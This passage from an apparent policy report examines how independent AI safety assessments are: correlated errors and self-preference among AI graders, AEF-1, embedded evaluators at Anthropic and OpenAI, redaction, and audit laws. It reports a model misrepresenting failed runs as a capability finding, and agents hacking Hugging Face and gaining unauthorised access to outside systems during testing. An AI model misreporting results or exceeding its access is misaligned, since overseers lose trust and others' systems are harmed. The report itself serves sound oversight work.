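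Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

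A larger panel of 32 models hardly helped, giving only about two effective votes on similar tasks (Li, Yu and Li, 2026, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*). Kohli estimates that panels of people give four to six effective votes on the same items, but that estimate treats the people as interchangeable, so it ignores friendships, shared training and a common employer.

The effective number is of limited use for detecting conflicts of interest, because correlation measures only errors that vary together from item to item. If a payment made every rater one grade more lenient on every answer, ρ might not change. Calculating ρ also requires correct answers, which safety audits often lack. An assessor could include some items that an outside panel had already settled and use them to measure both the correlation and any general leniency.

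### AI graders and self-preference

Paying people to read hundreds of thousands of answers is too expensive, so assessors use AI models as graders. One concern is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than other judges would. Self-preference is easy to mismeasure, because a model that writes the best answers should rank them first.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. This gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6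 Sol.

Counting wins alone would have given a different measure of how much each model favoured its own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other models also ranked its answers highest, and it placed them only 0.97 places higher than the others did. The smaller Qwen model ranked itself above only 18.8% of competitors, yet it also placed its own answers higher than the others did. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the study shows that models judge their own work differently from how other models judge it, but it cannot establish which judgements are right.

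An AI grader that favours its own maker's models can hide safety failures. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade 3,000 messages from simulated mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its own maker's messages an average of 4.14 out of 5, while the other two graders gave them 3.16. The OpenAI and Anthropic graders were slightly harder on their own makers' messages than the other graders were. Gemini was also lenient in general, marking 9.7% of the responses to people in crisis as failures, while Claude marked 30.8%.

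Keeman and Keeman had no financial ties to the three companies, but they propose their own grading model as the remedy, and their only human reference was one psychologist from their laboratory who had helped design the test. These connections call for caution about which grader was correct, but they don't explain why Gemini graded Google's messages so differently from how the other graders did.

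Some studies find little or no self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark whose graders also rated answers from their own model families, found no strong pattern of favouritism. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no self-preference in any of the three model families it tested. The size of the bias evidently depends on the models and the task, so an assessor has to measure it each time instead of applying a standard correction.

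Familiarity probably explains part of self-preference. Awuni and colleagues tested four older model families. No model graded its own answers, but graders still supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other graders did. Graders could predict these answers more easily, and adjusting for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found some self-preference even among the most predictable texts, where it was clear for coding tasks and barely present for health questions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises another possibility, that a model considers a certain style good and also writes in it, as a person might imitate an admired author.

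AI models also make mistakes unrelated to self-preference. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six recent models on real tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, a mistake that could make a capable model look harmless in an audit.

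### Is a grader from another company independent?

Barring a developer's models from grading that developer's outputs removes self-preference, and an accreditation body could check compliance from the grading logs. The ban should cover the developer's whole model family, because Ansari and colleagues found about the same bias when they pooled each maker's two models. The rule is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the replacement grader independent.

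Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were each between models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9. Part of that fall comes from having two fewer models, but Kohli also found that the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

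AI models also share a preference for model-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which five models chose between descriptions written by a person and by a model. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text, and the data would probably have revealed a preference of five percentage points. These were older models, but if newer ones share the preference, even a grader from another company could favour an AI's draft over a better one by a person.

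The graders may also share a preference for longer answers. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of about 1.3 places in the rankings. The longer answers may have been more useful, but if every grader on the panel favours length, a developer whose models write long answers could also benefit from that bias.

AI companies also have commercial relationships with one another. Google has invested in Anthropic, for example, and other developers compete with Anthropic. The maker of a grading model also controls access to it. Keeman and Keeman had planned to use a newer Gemini model but had to switch because Google limited them to about 8.5 requests a minute.

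A grader is not independent just because it comes from another company. Switching companies removes one bias but leaves most of the shared errors in place. Measured errors are a better basis for choosing graders than company names. Li and colleagues started with panels of the most accurate models and replaced at most two members with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. The panels' diversity rose by between 25% and 56%, and their accuracy also rose slightly.

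Averaging the graders' scores can hide a warning from the strictest one. An assessor could instead have a person read every answer on which the graders disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI graders gave conflicting safety labels on 10% to 20% of items. At that rate, people would have to read at least 10,000 of every 100,000 answers. People should also read a random sample of the answers on which the graders agree. If the graders were wrong on 9% of these, as in Kohli's study, a sample of 500 would contain about 45 errors.

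### Blinding, random allocation and different groups of raters

Raters who don't know whose model they are grading can't easily favour its developer. Assessors can remove names and logos, although a model's style may still reveal who made it. They can test whether the blinding worked as some drug trials do, by asking raters at the end to guess whose model it was. With six developers, random guesses would be right about one time in six, and a much higher rate would show that the blinding had failed.

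Blinding does much less for AI graders. When Ansari and colleagues showed graders the name of each answer's author on 200 questions, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names had not been reducing it. Rewriting every answer in one style seems to help more. Żatuchin cites a study in which this cut self-preference by a third to a half, though an assessor would have to check that the rewriting didn't remove the harmful detail.

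Random allocation stops an assessor from sending borderline answers to the most lenient rater. It also prevents accidental bias. If a rater like the one in *DisaBench* with a median of 2 graded all of one developer's outputs, and the rater with a median of 4 graded all of another's, the first developer would look much safer only because of who graded its outputs. For AI graders, the order of presentation should also be random. Awuni and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, and the grader changed its choice in 55.4% of cases. A computer can assign items and orders at random and keep a log that anybody with access can inspect.

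Experts should record their scores before they talk to each other. If a respected colleague speaks first and the others follow, their errors become more correlated. For ten experts, a rise in that correlation from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce the effective number of independent judges from 5.3 to 1.8. Timestamps make this rule easy to check, but they don't reveal informal conversations between experts.

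Discussion is still useful, because one expert may know something the others don't. Structured elicitation is meant to keep that benefit. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. A method from the mathematician Roger Cooke gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. This weighting is reasonable for estimating how often a safeguard fails, but the test scores may not show who is good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

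No procedure for combining answers makes up for a biased choice of experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned camp put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 20%, and the sceptical camp put it at 0.12%. If every expert gave their camp's figure, a panel of 11 concerned and 10 sceptical members would have a median of 20%. Replacing one concerned member with a sceptic would reduce the median to 0.12%. Organisers should therefore publish how they chose the panel and report the whole spread of answers.

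An assessor can also set quotas for raters from different groups and publish each group's scores separately, so that readers can see disagreements that an average would hide. Quotas won't remove an interest that all the raters share, such as an interest in reading quickly because they are paid per item.

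## Control over access, methods and publication

Raters and experts can judge only the material they receive, and the developer usually decides what that is. The developer can choose which systems an assessor examines, which tools the assessor uses, how long the assessor has, and what the assessor may publish. Any of these choices can change the verdict, even if the developer doesn't pay the assessor and everyone involved is honest.

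The simplest example is a limit on time or computing power, which can keep an assessor from seeing a rare failure. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run out of every 1,000. An assessor with the resources for 300 runs has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of seeing the misbehavior. With 3,000 runs, the chance rises to 95%. The smaller test will usually find nothing, and the assessor can truthfully report that. But a clean result from 300 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 1%, ten times the real one.

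The choice of method can matter as much. For its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR measured how fast the scores of the company's models were rising on a capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other analyses of the data produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer produced 1.4. Anthropic's early warning threshold is a doubling of overall progress, which the index does not quite measure, but anyone free to choose the analysis could have made the company look well below or well above a doubling.

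A developer can also choose when outsiders examine a model. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses risks from models at work inside the company, often long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do such work inside companies. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and a test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent that.

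### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is meant to limit this kind of influence. It comes with a checklist for assessors to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises its conditions on access, resources and freedom of analysis, and Bak-Coleman quotes those on control and disclosure.

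| Condition | What AEF-1 asks for | Difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open-ended queries to the system at least, and ideally access to the model's internal workings | Small, since logs record what the assessor could do |
| Resources | Enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests, and enough time for a thorough assessment | The amount needed depends on the question and on what early tests find |
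| Freedom of analysis | The assessor's own choice of scope, methods and presentation | A developer's suggestions may leave no record |
| Control and pay | No organisational or financial control by the developer, and no payment that depends on the findings | A contract shows fees but not hopes of future access |
| Disclosure | A clear statement of potential conflicts of interest | An assessor can answer a narrow question accurately and still leave out what matters |

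The minimum for access is only that an assessor can put open-ended queries to a model and read the answers, which is close to what an ordinary customer gets. Access to the model's internal workings would also let researchers look for signs that it had recognised a test. This minimum doesn't suit every kind of assessment. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident could not query the model involved, so the condition, taken literally, would disqualify an investigation that most people would want to happen. An incident investigation probably needs its own minimum, covering logs, witnesses and access to the affected systems.

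The condition on resources would be easier to check if assessors stated what each test could have detected. In the example above, a report might say that 300 runs would probably have missed any fault rarer than one run in 100. Readers could then see the effect of a small budget without deciding whether it was "adequate".

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 states that the "system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Bak-Coleman points out that this covers only the developer under assessment. The clause would not forbid OpenAI from controlling an assessor that was examining Anthropic, although section 2.4 requires the assessor to disclose any equity that a competitor holds. He cites the case of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of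 its embedded assessors. The public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a minority investor often has none. But a rival's stake gives the assessor a motive to be harsh and gives the rival a route to confidential information, so a rule that bars control by the developer should also bar control by its competitors.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation, and that it lets an assessor's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Adding a question to the checklist would easily close the gap on donors. The influence of future access is harder to address, because it comes from the assessor's expectations and disclosure wouldn't remove it. A contract could reduce it by requiring the developer to give the same assessor access to its next two models regardless of the first report's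 findings. The assessor would then risk less by reporting a harsh finding.

His complaint about length is less convincing. He contrasts AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which is about a page long. But that policy covers only conflicts of interest, whereas AEF-1 also has to cover model access, computing power and editorial freedom.

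### Designing a test and running it

AEF-1 sets conditions for judging a particular evaluation. Adan and colleagues' framework, PAAI, examines power, access, adequacy and independence to assess whether an evaluator's circumstances would ever allow it to meet those conditions.

Power consists of design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what a test measures and how it is scored. An evaluator may have it over a whole evaluation, including what counts as harm, or may only contribute tasks and translations under rules that others wrote. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test depends on. An evaluator has it if it controls those resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. A charitable grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while free credits from a technology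 company count only in part.

Access concerns the terms on which an evaluator uses the resources, such as who is eligible, when the arrangement expires, and whether the evaluator runs the model or only receives outputs someone else generated. Adequacy concerns technical quality and whether a test fits the setting it is supposed to describe. A safety test in English may be rigorous and still reveal little about how a model treats Kiswahili speakers. Independence means the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results, keep testing when new models come out, and test aggressively without losing access.

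Adan and colleagues applied the framework to African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They assessed 47 of more than 200 candidate sources for eligibility and kept 12 projects, which they coded from documents. Ten tested models or benchmarks. The other two, a critique of a medical benchmark and a review of AI in African universities, did not need to run any models. The projects showed three patterns of control, and a fourth appeared only among government institutes.

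| Pattern | Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or partly | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or no one | AfroBench, a test of African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Lelapa AI, a South African company |
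| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office |

Projects that controlled their design but not their infrastructure achieved partial independence at most. To check whether this was simply due to scarce resources in Africa, Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of all ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes in its three published joint tests. Most members are from high-income countries, yet the division of labour was similar, and the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling data to designing tasks. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, its researchers built tests of fraud, phishing and impersonation and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors, but there is no record of Kenya running a model.

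The finding about partial independence is partly true by definition. Adan and colleagues treat the ability to run, repeat and sustain tests as necessary for independence, so an evaluator that borrows everything it needs for testing could hardly score highly. The sample is also small and consists of projects with good public documentation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenya might have been able to run the models, although it didn't. Still, the joint tests show that a government institute can have its name on a report without being able to check the central results.

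The framework also fits assessors with much more money. METR chooses many of its own methods and has raised tens of millions of dollars, but when it works inside Anthropic, Anthropic controls the models, the records and the building. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment but accepted free tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models) and used most of them to analyse data. In PAAI's terms, this arrangement is much closer to dependent innovation than to full independence. A larger grant wouldn't change that, because METR can't buy access to an unreleased model.

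### The terms of five engagements

Five of METR's recent engagements show how much the terms can vary for a single assessor. METR takes no funding from frontier developers, so differences in pay can't explain the variation.

| Engagement | Subject | Access and duration | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents | Part of the monitoring system; one person for three weeks | Small team and narrow subject |
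| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Risk that internal agents run without human knowledge or permission | Best internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information; about four weeks | Companies could redact their information or leave silently |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | Work on site for six days | No queries to the model and no direct access to infrastructure data |
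| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's Risk Report | The section on misalignment | The internal report only; a fairly light desk review | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | The pace of AI research | Private report, internal data and about 15 interviews; roughly 2.5 full-time staff over eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

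METR says an Anthropic employee initiated the March exercise. This need not have biased the exercise, and METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. But one person testing part of a system can't say much about the rest of it. The most recent assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, compared with three in March, and could support a much broader conclusion.

At OpenAI, the investigators were short of both access and people. Charnock and colleagues report that the incident was so large that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Six days was very little time to check their work, although OpenAI had good reason to want a quick account. METR and Redwood returned later for a separate exercise. According to METR, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, and they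 too found new vulnerabilities.

The February pilot gave METR more editorial freedom than most such arrangements. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports to companies for approval. Under the pilot, the companies had no right to approve the public report and received a draft only as a courtesy, a week before planned publication. METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

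The option to leave silently is a more serious weakness. Suppose ten companies join a pilot on these terms, and two with poor monitoring withdraw before approving the release of any information. The report will accurately describe eight companies with sound monitoring but omit the two that withdrew. METR's pilot named four participants, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out. METR acknowledges this and says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Future pilots could publish the list of participants on the first day, which would make any later withdrawal visible without revealing secrets.

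The October review was limited in a different way, because the assessors saw only what Anthropic chose to write down. Such a review can find gaps in an argument but will probably miss evidence that the developer overlooked or left out. Jurkovic and colleagues expected METR's future work to be under different terms, since Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its new arrangements for evaluators.

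### What embedding adds, and what it costs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (quoted in Gyges). The evaluators' tasks include verifying that Anthropic keeps to its safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised employee-like access too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea.

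Anthropic began to carry this out in October. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that METR's team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. OpenAI has moved more cautiously, signing agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled a separate accord with the White House, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

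The best argument for embedding outside assessors is that it produces evidence nobody would otherwise have. Outsiders found new vulnerabilities in monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Preparing for their arrival can also help. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff discovered transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

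Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the fourth incident, which METR did not find. But the case also shows the danger of letting a developer select the evidence. If Anthropic's staff had not noticed the gap, METR could have studied every transcript it received without knowing that others were missing. An embedded assessor can reduce this danger by directly searching the company records it can access.

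Evaluators who work closely with a developer come to depend on its staff for explanations, and rotating evaluators only partly prevents the familiarity that comes with long contact. Evaluators also lose some privacy. The METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes, so the company could in principle see which files the evaluators open and work out what they suspect. A developer could promise not to monitor evaluators' activity except for security purposes and have a separate party hold the logs.

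It seems hard for one team to know a developer well and also keep its distance. An audit could instead use two teams from different organisations. The first would be embedded with the developer and gather the evidence, while the second would never work on site but would read the full unredacted report and question the first team about it. The second team would know less about the systems but would have fewer relationships to protect. The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations. This would add variety, but if they all work on site, they may all grow close to the same staff.

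Embedded assessments also need limits on what the assessor is trying to show. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims by the developer, which the evaluators then try to verify or falsify. For example, evaluators could try to disprove the claim that "our monitoring covers every internal agent." Because the developer writes the claims, it may leave out those it can't defend, so evaluators would need the right to add their own.

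### Confidentiality and selective use

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show that information to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This would serve the public better than showing it to nobody.

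Outside access creates security risks, because every extra person with access is another possible route for theft. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has drawn up a matrix of the risks that different kinds of access carry, and recommends harmonised tiers of access with matching security controls (RUSI, 2026). Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasising these risks, but the risks are real. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

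Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, and limiting what they can take off site. These measures would protect secrets better than sending copies of sensitive material to an outside office. But an employee may not mention a problem if a manager sits in to supervise the interview, which is why the AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter for candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

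Developers also want to decide when to use outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include the largest developers, says companies may bring in third parties "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how a developer carried out its own work, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. There is a sensible case for being selective, because the field has only a few hundred specialists and assessing a minor update to a model that several teams have just tested would waste their time.

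The developer knows where its weaknesses are, so it can steer an assessor away from them. Suppose 20 internal systems need examination, four have a serious fault, and the assessor has time for five. If the developer picks the five, it can avoid every faulty one. If the assessor picks at random, the chance of including at least one is 72%. Random choice would waste some effort on unimportant systems, so a better rule might let the developer nominate three and the assessor choose the other two. Even if all three nominated systems were free of serious faults, two random choices from the remaining 17 would include a faulty one 43% of the time. A log could record who chose each system.

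Timing raises the same problem. Charnock and colleagues list four possibilities: visits when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. They recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. That seems right for companies whose systems change every few weeks, since a developer that controlled the timing could invite assessors just after fixing its monitoring and not again until the next overhaul.

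### Redaction and editorial control

It is useful for a developer to have the right to correct an assessor's factual mistakes and to remove a password or a customer's name. But a developer that can remove sensitive facts can also remove embarrassing ones. Even if it removes nothing false or unfavourable, it can change what readers believe by choosing which true statements to publish.

The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly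 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the doubt, which readers of an early warning most need to know about. The public learned of that doubt only because an outside reader had seen both versions and could publish the difference.

The same engagement shows the limits of that remedy. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but not most of its strongest evidence, which Anthropic said it had redacted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are better than silence because they help readers tell how much they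 are taking on trust. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason is difficult to dismiss, because competitors might copy published details of how a company speeds up its research, which could lead to the faster race that many safety researchers fear. But the same reason could be used to withhold nearly any strong evidence about the pace of AI research, since nearly all of it could help a competitor. A redaction rule based on commercial secrecy will therefore remove the most evidence on the questions where the public most needs it.

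The AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes a narrower rule that would give evaluators full editorial control and allow only a time-limited redaction process to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Charnock and colleagues likewise want a narrowly defined right to redact, which couldn't be used to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and want assessors to state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They also recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly.

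"Intellectual property" could still cover almost everything a developer knows about training. An outside reader would help to prevent that. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted original and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Redactions to an assessor's own report could be reviewed in the same way. A rule might require the developer to give each redaction a category and an expiry date, and a second assessor with the full text to certify that the category fits. Missing labels would be easy to spot, and any unlabelled passage could be published in full. Expiry dates would do developers fairly little harm, since year-old technical details tend to have lost much of their commercial value in this field, though anything useful to attackers might have to stay secret for longer.

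Assessors who can't tell the public about a danger may still be able to tell somebody with the power to act. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the findings, and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessment matures, they recommend telling a government body about concerns that remain unresolved. They also want the developer to publish a list of the recommendations it intends to adopt. The AI Evaluator Forum adds that communication with the board should be prompt and unfiltered. Otherwise, managers may make a warning that criticises them much milder before passing it on.

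### Legal safe harbour and retaliation

Researchers with no contract have even less protection than invited assessors. They use a model through an ordinary account, and the developer may treat their attempts to make it misbehave as a breach of its terms and close the account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to do this to people who research in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for one. According to a policy brief from HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, people who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have such promises from companies, established norms for disclosure and some protection from the US Department of Justice, while research on AI safety and trustworthiness had nothing comparable.

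Most of a safe harbour can be made operational. The developer's promise is public, lawsuits and account closures can be observed, and a court could refuse to enforce terms that the developer had promised to waive. It is harder to agree on what counts as good faith, because someone who wants to misuse a model may do much the same things as someone testing it. Requiring researchers to register their plans in advance would help to distinguish the two, but it would also warn the developer. Unlike embedding, a safe harbour lets people whom the developer would never have invited look for problems. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly describes embedded evaluations as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

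Instead of suing an invited assessor, a developer can retaliate more subtly by not inviting it again. The forum's letter includes requests for protection against retaliatory litigation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but neither would restore lost access. A developer could sign a contract granting access for a fixed term, say two years, and agree to publish its reasons if it ended the access early. It might still invent a reason, but it would have to defend it in public.

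### Objections to voluntary access

Gyges doubts that any of this amounts to oversight. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and the comparison does seem misleading on that point. But the objection proves less than he suggests, because METR has published disagreements with Anthropic and found faults that the company didn't know about. Both are useful even if METR can't force anyone to act, and they support calling METR a source of evidence, though not a regulator.

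Others question whether access will produce anything the public can use. In October, Evelyn Aswad asked in Just Security's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach provides meaningful oversight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects to treating access as evidence, and Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is particularly hard to repeat. If only one team has seen a system that changes weekly, and the developer has redacted the details, nobody else can repeat the test. Assessors could keep the exact model version, prompts and logs in a sealed archive on the developer's premises, so that a later team could at least rerun the work.

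CDT warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. That could happen if a developer advertised its embedded assessors while confining them to its safest systems. Apollo Research worries that a developer might proceed even after assessors find serious problems. A developer could answer both concerns by publishing the terms of access before the work begins, including what the assessors may not examine, and by responding in writing to each finding. It could still refuse the same assessors access in the future.

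## How laws, codes and accords define an independent assessor

A developer that has given assessors generous access can decline to renew their contract. A law can remove that choice by requiring yearly audits, but the developer may then hire the most lenient auditor the law allows. Legislators who require audits must therefore decide who counts as independent. Several American states took up the question in 2026, while Europe already had rules for online platforms and some high-risk AI systems. New York City's older law on hiring software provides evidence of how such a rule works in practice.

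| Instrument | Who must have an assessment | Status in December 2026 | Who picks the assessor | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m | Signed; audits required from 1 January 2028 | The developer | Summary and redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; it regulates auditors | Signed; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | The audited company | The auditor's registration details |
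| California SB 813 | Nobody | Signed; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The assessed company | The state's criteria for assessors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | In force; study due by 1 November 2026 | Not addressed | Nothing about any audit |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions | Voluntary; published July 2025 | The developer | Summaries, where needed |
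| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Makers of some high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Usually the maker | Basic details of certificates |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The largest online platforms and search engines | In force; first reports published in 2024 | The platform | Redacted report |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Enforced since July 2023 | The employer or the tool's vendor | Summary of results |
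| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The developer | No publication duty announced |

The assessed company picks its own assessor under nearly all of these arrangements. None uses random assignment, which was part of the reform package that worked in Gujarat.

### Illinois: a duty to be audited

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned, with their affiliates, over $500 million in the previous year. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter, it is the first American state AI law to require independent auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

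The Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". For example, Anthropic has invested in the interpretability company Goodfire, so it could not hire Goodfire for such an audit while it held that stake. OpenAI could, because the rule does not cover a competitor's investment. The Act also forbids payment that depends on the audit's results.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, and an ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't, since the Act permits payment. A consulting firm that earned $50 million a year helping customers install a developer's models would have good reason to keep that developer happy, but a court might decide that it had no financial interest in the developer itself. The rule also doesn't specify whether the shareholdings of an auditor's staff count as the auditor's own.

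Illinois does not explicitly ban job negotiations, family ties or auditors assessing their own earlier work. Instead, the audit report must list everyone involved, their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing them, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and must describe and justify what it removes. These grounds would rarely cover a marriage or a former job, so readers should normally learn about the ties that the auditor declares.

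A developer that fails to get the required audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer the audit duty covers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who hides a conflict from its client. State officials have a right to see the report, but only with the developer's redactions.

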